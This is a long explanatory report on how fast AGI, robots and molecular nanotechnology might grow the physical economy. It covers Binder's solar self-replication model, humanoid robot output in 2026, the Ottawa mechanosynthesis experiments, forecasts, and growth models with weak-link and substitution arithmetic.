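The economy must also build the smelters, chip plants and trucks that make the system. The faster it grows, the younger its factories are on average, and the less output there is to share the energy that went into them. For a growth rate of λ per day, Binder's figures give

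λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

The term with 154 is the cost of the factories. Solving the equation gives λ = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building plants raise it to 16 days. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain.

The design depends on several things that nobody has yet done at scale. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes about 25% in the field for a year. The battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used Claude to design the lightest plant that could do each job, and some of these plants are much lighter than today's. For example, his transport fleet recovers the energy used to build it 19 times as fast as American trucking does. But he assumes that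 making each material takes as much energy as it does in industry today, roughly three to four times the theoretical minimum.

Binder estimates that the known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts. The world uses about 18 terawatts, so reaching that limit would take two and a half doublings, or about six weeks at 16 days each. Iodine could come from seawater, though, and other cell designs might avoid caesium.

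The study's larger limitation is that it covers only energy. With the production methods of 2017, free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with his power system, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains. The case for an economy that doubles in about a year is therefore much stronger than the case for one that doubles in weeks, which remains a conjecture.

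### What nanotechnology would still add

Binder left molecular manufacturing out of his design, but he considers how it would affect the time energy production takes to double. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and power lines much like those in his design, so doubling would still take weeks. If it could do everything where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

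That is far slower than the 10,000 seconds Drexler's production systems would take to double. Even if industry could make Binder's film with the least energy that physics allows, a square metre would take about 31,000 seconds at average output to generate that much energy. A solar-powered nanofactory economy would therefore need a thinner film or another energy source to double as fast as its machines could.

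Land also limits growth on Earth. Binder estimates that covering all of it with his panels, which nobody would want to do, would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only 8.4 doublings of what the world uses now.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to reach 6,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated economy with 2017 methods | 1 year | 8.4 years |
| Binder's solar system | 16 days | 4.4 months |
| Nanotechnology that uses its energy on the spot | perhaps 3 days | 25 days |

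These times leave out the years it would take to reorganise today's economy. Even so, ordinary factories would reach the limit within about a decade, and nanotechnology could save at most eight years or so. Its stronger advantage would be in making products that no number of ordinary factories could make, such as Drexler's sugar-cube supercomputer and his motors.

### Drexler's view and Wang's "mundane singularity"

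Drexler did more than anyone to persuade people that nanotechnology would transform the world, yet he now ranks physical technologies below AI. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he asks readers to treat the subject as a heads-up and says his wider argument largely does not depend on nanotechnology.

Drexler still expects nanotechnology to cut the cost of spaceflight by a factor of ten or more and to help remove excess carbon from the atmosphere within about a decade. He also thinks AI has reopened the route to it through protein design. But he argues that policymakers can plan for the effects of AI without counting on nanotechnology. Someone could accept this and still believe that nanofactories would be much faster than robots. Drexler's opinion supports the case for ordinary machinery, but he gives no growth rates.

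Brian Wang took a related position in 2008, when he wrote about a "mundane singularity," a group of large gains that needed neither AGI nor molecular nanotechnology. Over the years, his candidates have included robots, self-driving vehicles, 3D printing, cheaper spaceflight, mass-produced nuclear reactors and tall buildings assembled from factory-made parts.

Several of these came about. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, reusable rockets have made it much cheaper to reach orbit, and factories have installed millions of robots. 3D printing found many uses but did not replace ordinary manufacturing. A Chinese company put up a 57-storey tower in 19 working days in 2015, but few builders have followed its example. Nobody mass-produces power reactors.

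Output still grew at an ordinary rate. This fits Binder's explanation of why present economies grow slowly. Each of these technologies improved one part of the economy without making it possible to manufacture workers.

### Robots in 2026

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock grew by 9% that year, fast enough to double in about eight years. The federation forecasts only gradual growth in installations, from a little over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a set movement. Binder argues that their main weakness has always been control. They have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance.

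Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 in 2025, about eight in ten of the world's total (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives just over 22,000 worldwide, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who put China's shipments alone above 40,000. By either figure, output has more than doubled in a year. China expects to make over 100,000 in all of 2026. If the world made that many and then doubled production every year, it would take a little over 13 years to reach a billion robots a year.

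A short doubling time in the news can be misleading. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the manufacturer PrimeBOT went from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in two weeks, which is as fast as Binder's solar system. This happened because a new production line had reached full speed, not because the robots built one another. At a steady 5,000 robots every two weeks, the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight.

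The closest thing to robots building robots is a plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. It is designed to make more than 10,000 humanoids a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, so the plant seems intended to run little more than one shift a day.

Mixnews' *В Китае запустили необычную "суперфабрику", где роботы делают гуманоидов* (2026) reports that robots at the Liuzhou plant load and unload pallets, feed components to the line and move materials between work areas, while industrial arms help with assembly, which involves more than 2,000 screws per robot. Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* cites company officials who say that robots with cameras and touch sensors also pick up small parts and fit them. People still work in the plant, and UBTECH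 has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own, according to Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). The plant also needs a steady supply of parts, so it is still an ordinary factory by Hall's standard, which requires a system to make every part it contains.

Robots have done useful work elsewhere. For ten months of 2025, a model called Figure 02 did a narrow, repetitive job at BMW's plant in South Carolina, placing metal parts for welding. It contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

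La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line in Fremont, California, in 2026. Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. For now Tesla is keeping the robots in-house for testing and data collection, and Musk says reliability is still a central obstacle.

Demand is uncertain too. Levi Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that manufacturers have shown they can build humanoids in quantity but must still show that the machines are reliable and cheap enough to be worth buying. Binder assumes in his model that AGI will solve this problem, because an AI that could do any remote job could also learn to operate a robot. If he is right, the factories now opening in China would give the first AGI a head start. But if robots stay unreliable for mechanical reasons, such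 as hands that wear out, better software would help less, and the yearly doublings would have to wait for better hardware.

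## Whether molecular manufacturing is possible and how far AI could speed it up

No one has yet built a nanofactory, and people who doubt that anyone will soon give different reasons. Some think the laws of physics and chemistry rule it out. Others think it could exist but see no series of buildable steps that leads to it. Still others accept that such steps exist but think they consist mostly of laboratory work, which greater intelligence would do little to speed up. AGI could not change the laws of physics, but it might find a series of steps that people have missed, and it could speed up the parts of the work that consist of thinking.

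### Whether physics permits it

Drexler's central argument in *Nanosystems* is that a machine can control a chemical reaction if it holds the molecules steadily enough. Heat makes every part of a machine shake, and a tool that shakes too much will sometimes bond its load to the wrong atom. The amount of shaking depends on the temperature T and on the tool's stiffness, meaning how much force it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance. With k as Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy,

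typical displacement = √(kT ÷ stiffness)

At room temperature, heat typically moves a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip would have to move six times as far as usual to end up closer to the wrong atom. That should happen about once in a billion tries. A tip a tenth as stiff would miss about one time in 20. This need for stiffness is why Drexler wanted machines made of diamond and similar materials. Cooling the tool to 77 kelvin (−196 °C) would halve the shaking.

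The speeds he proposed are more plausible than they sound. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second. At one atom per operation, about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices could make a kilogram of diamond in 10,000 seconds. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the robot arm in Drexler's book at four million atoms. At that size, 5 × 10¹⁵ carbon arms would weigh less than half a gram, though the machinery to feed, power and cool them would weigh far more. Rintamaki concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower and weaker than the book suggests.

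Living cells prove that one form of molecular manufacturing is possible. A ribosome is a molecular machine with a precise atomic structure, and it joins amino acids into proteins in the order set by the cell's genes. But it works in water, has flexible parts, and relies on diffusion to bring in its materials, so it doesn't show that stiff machinery in a vacuum could make diamond.

Critics often think Drexler claims more than he does. He told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. Many arrangements of atoms would not hold together long enough for a machine to finish them. Blue and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows of a surface, and the atoms left behind moved by themselves to form a new pair between the rows. Designers therefore need structures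 that are stable at every stage of construction as well as when finished.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, was the best-known critic of molecular manufacturing. In 2001 he raised two objections in Scientific American. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that controlling a reaction would mean controlling about ten atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many manipulators. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the atoms would stick to the manipulator and couldn't be released.

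In 2003, Drexler and Smalley debated in Chemical & Engineering News whether molecular manufacturing is possible. Drexler said he had never proposed using a separate finger to control each atom. A tool would carry a reactive group on its tip, and the surrounding bonds would keep the other atoms in place. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that they need water and that biology can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his machines would position molecules mechanically and work without water. Smalley did not believe that mechanical motion alone could steer a reaction, and he accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

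Experiments have since answered part of this. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay written for people interested in cryonics, argues that the Ottawa results turn the fat and sticky fingers objections into design problems. That is partly fair, because a tool can hold a reactive pair of carbon atoms, carry it to a chosen spot and leave it there. But Smalley's doubt about how much of chemistry would work this way remains open, because the experimenters have so far placed only one kind of fragment on one material.

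The US National Research Council reviewed whether molecular manufacturing is possible in its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*. Its committee concluded that people could calculate the performance of these manufacturing systems in theory but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that engineers would eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments to test the models. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler describes the recommendations as favourable. The committee supported research but did not endorse his performance figures.

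In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher who spent about nine months of full-time work on nanotechnology strategy, gave a 50% chance that stiff, fast, complex molecular machinery is possible at all. If it is, he gave a 10–50% chance that it could also make a wide range of products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produce its own weight in three days. The combined chance is 5–25%. Including other designs, such as softer machines, raised his estimate to 20–70%. He called all these numbers unstable guesses. Even a researcher who took the subject seriously could still doubt that nanofactories are possible in principle.

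### Building from diamond or from protein

Engineers could try to make stiff parts from the start, using a scanning probe microscope in a vacuum to add atoms to a crystal. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to do this with diamond. It hoped to finish every step before the nanofactory itself by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

The group's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with a few blurred images. A microscope tip loses its shape when it touches a surface. Experimenters working on silicon can restore it on the spot with a voltage pulse or a gentle push, but Moriarty's team had to move the tip from the diamond to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Without clear images, the team could not have told whether a reaction had worked. It switched to silicon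 and did better.

The other route, which Drexler proposed in 1981, starts with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape, so someone who could design the chain could design a small machine. The first protein machines would hold reactive molecules in position to build stiffer machines, which would then build even stiffer ones. Cells can make proteins by the trillion, so this route would allow mass production from the start, whereas a microscope builds one thing at a time.

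The protein route's weakness is that it has to move from soft machines in water to stiff ones in a vacuum. By the calculation above, a flexible tool misses far more often than a stiff one. One reader of a sceptical essay on nanotechnology argued that machines without diamond's stiffness would end up much like living cells, with materials that drift, steps that sometimes fail and systems for repair and recycling. Snodin still found the protein route more promising than the one using microscopes. As of 2022, though, nobody had used protein structures to position and assemble other molecules, which might be the route's first step.

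The routes could also be combined. Rintamaki treats proteins as a possible starting point and stiff machinery as the final form. Another forum writer suggested engineered cells that use materials such as diamond or carbon nanotubes, which industry can supply but ordinary cells can't make.

### What the experiments have achieved

Physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. Those atoms rested on cold nickel. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, which meant breaking and remaking strong chemical bonds. Rintamaki considers the paper reporting this work one of the most important in the field's history, but an experimental "dark age" followed.

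CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa has done the most to end it. Damian Allis, one of its principal scientists, joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The group reported its first mechanosynthesis in December 2025, about 17 years later.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the needle are arranged, and the arrangement can change with every touch. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) reports avoiding this problem by using tall molecules as the probes, whose structure is known because chemists made them. After using one molecule, the operators move the silicon chip over a fresh one and return to the same atoms.

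They first used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms. Hydrogen binds more strongly to the molecule's carbon tip than to silicon, but at a distance an energy barrier keeps it on the silicon. As the surfaces approach each other, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes, so the atom moves to the tip without heat or electric current. The table gives the results of this and the later experiments. All the carbon work took place at 4 kelvin.

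| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from coated silicon (Barrera and colleagues) | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms on coated silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it (Cowie and colleagues) | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four (Cowie and colleagues) | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well (Cowie and colleagues) | 27 of 32 | 84% |
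| Place a pair of carbon atoms on bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool at 4 kelvin (Blue and colleagues) | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| The same at 77 kelvin (Blue and colleagues) | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The four-carbon chains matter more than the patterns because making them means bonding carbon to carbon, as a machine that built diamond would have to do. Cowie and colleagues found that the chains stayed intact for days, but they made none longer than four atoms, and each chain is attached to the silicon at both ends. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to molecular manufacturing: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, an electric motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa group has reached the first and is working towards the second.

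Success rates above 90% are excellent for a new kind of chemistry and hopeless for a nanofactory. Building two four-carbon chains side by side takes all four of the coated-silicon carbon steps, and the chance of completing them without a mistake is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

Building Drexler's four-million-atom arm would take two million placements of carbon pairs. For an even chance of finishing without an error, the failure rate would have to fall from 7% to about one in three million, roughly a 200,000-fold improvement. The 163 consecutive successes in the last two rows are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%, so they don't show that such reliability is close.

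Error correction could make the requirement much easier to meet. If operators could find and repair every mistake, a 7% failure rate would add only about 7% to the work. In one simple case, Blue and colleagues used another tool to remove a stray silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface. But 11 of Cowie and colleagues' 351 attempts failed and left features they could neither repeat nor explain, and a machine can't be programmed to repair damage that nobody understands.

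The process is also slow. Each molecular tool works only once, and nobody has reloaded one or run many in parallel. No other laboratory has repeated the work, and CBN treats the underlying data as its intellectual property.

AI has begun to operate similar microscopes. Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that located carbon monoxide molecules on copper, decided where each should go and learned by trial and error how to push them. It arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, using about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. Electrons in the honeycomb behaved as they do in graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. The system only slid molecules across a surface, so this was not mechanosynthesis. A person sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. Each move took about a minute, and a Drexler device would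 be 60 million times faster.

Atomic precision doesn't always require extreme cold or a minute for every atom. MIT (2026) reported that its researchers and colleagues had moved tens of thousands of atoms inside a material within minutes, at about room temperature. However, they used an electron beam to rearrange atoms already in the material, not to build new objects by joining molecules.

### Drexler's claim that design will set the pace

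For most of the 40 years after Drexler's 1981 paper, people could not reliably design proteins, because they could not predict how a given chain of amino acids would fold. AI has largely solved this. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chain, and newer models generate chains for shapes that don't exist in nature. Drexler says this has unblocked the path to nanotechnology. He warns that the path still runs through several more generations of materials and devices after proteins, but he expects design to remain the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work goes. He also says that existing software can easily model the machinery.

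If he is right, AGI would greatly shorten the programme, because most of the time would otherwise be spent working out what to build.

However, AlphaFold's success depended on well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined in the laboratory over about half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. The Ottawa papers report fewer than 200 attempts at each of a few reactions. Before an AI could learn mechanosynthesis the way AlphaFold learned protein folding, people or robots would have to collect the data.

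### titotal's case that the laboratory will set the pace

The strongest objection comes from a 2023 essay by titotal, a computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argued that extra intelligence would not make molecular manufacturing quick, because theory can't replace experiment. The equations of quantum mechanics can be solved exactly only for the smallest systems, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Experimenters also have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out what went wrong last time, so an AI can't run a hundred thousand experiments in a minute the way it can play a hundred thousand games of Go.

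An AGI would therefore have to either hire people to run its experiments and work at their speed, or use a specialised automated laboratory, which people would first have to build. titotal thought building one would probably take more than a few years, and guessed that, at the 2023 rate of progress, nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they were possible at all.

Part of the essay is now out of date. It described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as fairly dead and said that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. Three years later the Ottawa group was placing hundreds of pairs, though on silicon. The essay also noted that unprotected tools might fuse or pick up stray hydrogen. The Ottawa tools keep their protective iodine atom until just before use, and unwanted hydrogen spoiled only nine of 351 attempts.

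The new results nevertheless support titotal's main point about theory. The researchers calculated the strengths of the two bonds that compete for the carbon pair when the tool pulls away. They found the bond to the tool slightly stronger than the bond to the silicon, which suggested that the carbon would, if anything, come back with the tool. On coated silicon, however, it nearly always stayed behind. The calculated difference was too small to show where the carbon would end up, so the researchers needed the experiment to find out.

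Theory worked better for the tool that removes silicon. The chemists calculated that swapping germanium for carbon would make the bond that had been breaking about 5% stronger, and the new tool never left its carbon behind. Good design probably saved them from testing many other tools. So intelligence can reduce the number of experiments a programme needs, even where it can't replace them.

One commenter replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligent AIs could build nanofactories within a few years, not how fast human research was moving. Insight would then be abundant, and progress would be limited by either experiments or computing power for simulations. The commenter thought that people could do the physical work without setting the AIs' pace, and that the AIs could build a specialised laboratory in a year or two with a country's cooperation. The commenter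 guessed there was a 50% chance of some kind of powerful nanofactory and only a 5% chance that it would consist of diamond-like material. titotal agreed that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria were very likely possible in principle, but doubted that a million superintelligences would exist so soon or would cooperate.

They disagree more about how quickly AI could build and run laboratories than about chemistry. People who expect an industrial explosion believe AI could direct human workers well and then replace them with robots. If they are right, titotal's two choices would look much better, and ordinary robots would come first and speed up the arrival of nanotechnology.

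How much AI could help may also differ between the two routes. Protein designers can order new DNA, put it into bacteria and have a protein to test within weeks, so faster design helps them a lot. The microscope route needs custom molecules, very clean surfaces and liquid helium. Drexler's claim fits the early stages of the protein route well, while titotal was writing mainly about diamond.

### A 40-year programme with fast thinking

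Suppose people would need 40 years to develop molecular manufacturing, with 20 years spent on design and 20 on experiments that nobody can speed up. If AI made design ten times faster, development would take 22 years. Infinitely fast design would reduce that to 20, so almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold speedup.

More generally, let s be the share of the programme that is experiment, d the factor by which AI speeds up design and e the factor by which it speeds up experiments:

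years needed = 40 × [(1 − s) ÷ d + s ÷ e]

Some experiments can run in parallel. If half of the experimental time goes on tests that don't depend on each other's results, and ten laboratories share those tests, the experimental part would take 55% as long. If the laboratories are also automated and work 168 hours a week instead of 40, all the experimental work might go about four times faster again. The table assumes infinitely fast design throughout.

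| Share of the programme that is experiment | Experiments at today's pace | Half of them shared among ten laboratories | The same laboratories, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 years | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 11 years | 2.8 years |
| 80% | 32 years | 17.6 years | 4.4 years |

The last column is optimistic. It leaves out the time needed to build the laboratories, and some experiments, like the one at Oak Ridge, already ran day and night. AI also can't shorten the time it takes to cool a microscope or grow a crystal. On the other hand, the table doesn't account for AI choosing better experiments. If good theory let it skip half of them, every figure would halve.

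Whether the programme takes one year or 32 therefore depends much more on laboratories than on how clever the AI is. The figures in the table also assume that people would need 40 years. If they would need a century, every figure would be two and a half times as large.

The Ottawa group's history gives a rough idea of how much of the work is experimental. Freitas and Merkle began studying tools for placing carbon pairs in the early 2000s and published a theoretical set of tools for building diamond in 2008. The company reported placing its first carbon pairs in 2026. A few years of theory seem to have been followed by almost two decades of getting it to work, which would put the experimental share nearer 80% than 20%. But the delay partly reflects how few people were trying. Snodin estimated that the world spent only $10–100 million a year on well-directed research, and AGI could presumably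 attract far more. The later steps might also involve more design, since nobody has yet had to lay out a machine with billions of parts.

### Forecasts

Early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1986 Drexler expected molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. In 1999 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that they would arrive by 2010.

Snodin's 2022 estimates are the most careful available. He thought researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years, and he gave a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Assuming that it is possible at all, his median date was 2110. He calculated the chance that it would arrive by 2040 with AI's help separately:

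16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI develops it in time) ≈ 3%

Together these give 4–5%. Snodin invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and the 16% now looks much too low. Raising it to 90% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 18%. The 40% should probably rise too, because if AI arrives earlier, more years remain before 2040. The chance without AI hardly matters, since few people now expect to reach 2040 without it.

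The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 40%, which is also the number with the least evidence. Epoch AI made the same complaint about the whole field in July 2026. It quoted the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who argues that superhuman AIs would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But Cotra's conclusion also requires that a shortage of excellent workers be the main obstacle to such technologies, and almost nobody has checked whether it is.

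Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, state their assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast, with what equipment), and then estimate how long the work would take. This would not require predicting what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AIs that only matched human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, the exercise would at least identify the obstacles.

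Calculations of this kind have correctly predicted technologies before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and *Nanosystems*, now 34 years old, could still turn out to be a failure.

Snodin's threshold of $1,000 a kilogram and three days could define a nanofactory. The estimate would then need a list of the experiments on each route, with how long each takes and which must wait for others. A 2007 roadmap that Drexler worked on and a study by the scientist Adam Marblestone could supply some entries, but both predate the AI workers whose effect Epoch AI wants to measure.

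## How far the physical economy limits what cheap thinking can add

The economic effect of both AGI and nanofactories will depend on how many of the things people buy become cheaper, even if nanofactories arrive soon after AGI. A company that gets all its thinking done for almost nothing still has to buy steel, land and electricity, and these costs are the main reason to expect less from software-only AGI.

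### Hanson's argument from spending shares

Robin Hanson compares the two technologies by the share of spending that each could affect, and concludes that cheap minds matter much more than cheap factories. He has put manufacturing at about 15% of the economy and energy at under 10%, though in IEEE Spectrum he put manufacturing at less than 10% of American GDP. He wrote that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital for manufacturing much cheaper. Wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and he thinks much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, since a company's profits largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs.

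Hanson starts from diminishing returns. Doubling a computer's power makes writing a letter only slightly faster, because the processor was only one of the things slowing the work. He thinks economies behave the same way. Mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of the total, so a breakthrough in only one of them can't change the growth rate much. But every industry is short of human time and attention.

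A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that nanotechnology would also transform shops, transport, construction, utilities, food service and health care. The objection is fair if nanotechnology works as its supporters hope, since very strong, cheap materials would change how people build houses and vehicles, and tiny machines might change medicine. But staff account for much of the cost of a hospital or a restaurant, and a nanofactory does not replace them. The reader also expected that once machines could rearrange matter cheaply, most human work would be deciding what to make and programming the machines. That work is thinking, so the objection partly supports Hanson, because AGI would become more valuable as nanotechnology achieved more.

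### Making thinking and fabrication 100 times cheaper

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of all spending goes to thinking that AGI could do, 15% to fabrication that nanofactories could do, and 55% to everything else. Suppose also that each technology makes its part 100 times cheaper.

If inputs can't replace one another, every product needs the same mix of them as before. With cheap thinking, goods that used to cost $100 would cost

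$30 ÷ 100 + $15 + $55 = $70.30

and the same resources would produce 100 ÷ 70.30 = 1.42 times as much.

If people can replace one input with another fairly easily, they buy much more of an input when it becomes cheap. In a standard middle case, they buy just enough more to keep its share of spending the same. Output then rises by a factor of 100^0.30, or about 4.0.

| What becomes 100 times cheaper | Increase if inputs can't replace one another | Increase if spending shares stay fixed |
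|---|---|---|
| Thinking (30% of spending) | 1.42 times | 4.0 times |
| Fabrication (15%) | 1.17 times | 2.0 times |
| Both (45%) | 1.80 times | 7.9 times |
| Half of all spending, on physical production of every kind | 1.98 times | 10 times |
| That half and thinking (80%) | 4.81 times | 40 times |

If the reader of Hanson's blog were right that nanotechnology could cheapen far more than manufacturing, it would add more than cheap thinking does, as the last two rows show.

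When inputs can't replace one another, the two technologies together raise output by slightly more than the 1.67-fold gain found by multiplying their separate effects (1.42 × 1.17). Once thinking costs almost nothing, fabrication makes up 21% of the remaining cost instead of 15%, so making it cheap is worth more. This bonus disappears if spending shares are fixed, so the arithmetic gives only weak support to the idea that AGI and nanotechnology would amplify each other's effects. How easily inputs can replace one another matters more, since it changes the gain from cheap thinking from 42% to about 300%.

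### Why one-off gains understate machines that reproduce

An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 20 years to reach 1.80 times its original size and 70 years to reach 7.9 times. Gaining that much at once would be remarkable, but growth would return to its old rate once prices stopped falling. The calculation treats a nanofactory as a cheaper way to make products and leaves out the possibility that it could make another nanofactory.

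Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what changes when machines can do all the work of making machines:

growth rate = (share reinvested × machines each machine can build in a year) − share that wears out

If each machine can build one more machine a year, the owners reinvest half of the output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, then the stock of machines grows by 40% a year. It is 29 times as large after ten years and more than 800 times as large after 20. If engineers also improve the rate at which machines build machines, growth keeps accelerating.

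Manufacturing's 15% share is a poor guide to this process, because it comes from an economy in which factories can't copy themselves without people. But the formula applies only if machines do every job in the loop, including design, mining and repairs. If one essential job still needs a person, the number of people eventually limits the number of machines.

Consumption might grow more slowly than the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines reproduce but consumer goods still need human labour. If capital earns a steady third of the income from making those goods, consumption grows about a third as fast as the machines, or roughly 12% a year in the example. If machines substitute for people less well than this assumes, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive. Such a country could have hundreds of times more machinery and still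 have long waiting lists for home care.

Natural resources would slow growth too. They receive less than 5% of income today. If their share stayed at 5% while machines took over all human work, then in the long run

growth rate = rate of technological progress ÷ share of income going to inputs that can't multiply

At present, the fixed inputs, labour and natural resources, together receive about two-thirds of income, so technological progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5% a year. If natural resources, with a 5% share of income, were the only fixed input, the same progress would give growth of 20% a year (1% ÷ 0.05).

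Trammell and Korinek think a harder limit is unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because people use so little of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though if that use doubled every year, it would soon reach the total available. A scarce resource's share of income may also not stay small just because it is small today. If nothing can replace the resource, its price keeps rising until its owners receive nearly all income.

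### Weak links

Growth economists disagree about whether the slowest inputs would hold AGI back. Those who think they would often call these inputs "weak links". The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his model after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle depended on those seals, however good its other parts were.

Charles Jones of Stanford has developed the argument furthest. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Earlier technologies support this. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest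 for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became completely free. Let s be those tasks' share of GDP, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is zero if they can't replace one another and one if spending shares stay fixed. For any σ below one,

increase in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

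They assume that half of what workers earn, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of it free would raise GDP by only 19%. With a σ of 0.5 the increase is 50%, and with 0.75 output more than triples. (Conversable Economist describes the 19% as the effect of replacing half of all economic inputs. The formula gives about 35% for that, so the figure probably refers to half of labour.)

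Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* gets a larger answer from similar numbers. It estimates that people could do 34% of job tasks remotely and finds that automating them would roughly double the American economy, even with a σ of 0.5. The difference comes from what happens to the displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti leave the rest of the economy as it was. Epoch AI assumes that half of the displaced workers move into jobs that require them to be there in person, which enlarges that workforce by about a quarter:

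1.52 × 1.26 ≈ 1.9

If everything that automation frees could move into the remaining work, the exponent in the formula would rise from σ ÷ (1 − σ) to 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3, freed resources unused | σ = 0.3, freed resources move | σ = 0.5, freed resources unused | σ = 0.5, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
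| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 75% | 1.8 times | 7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

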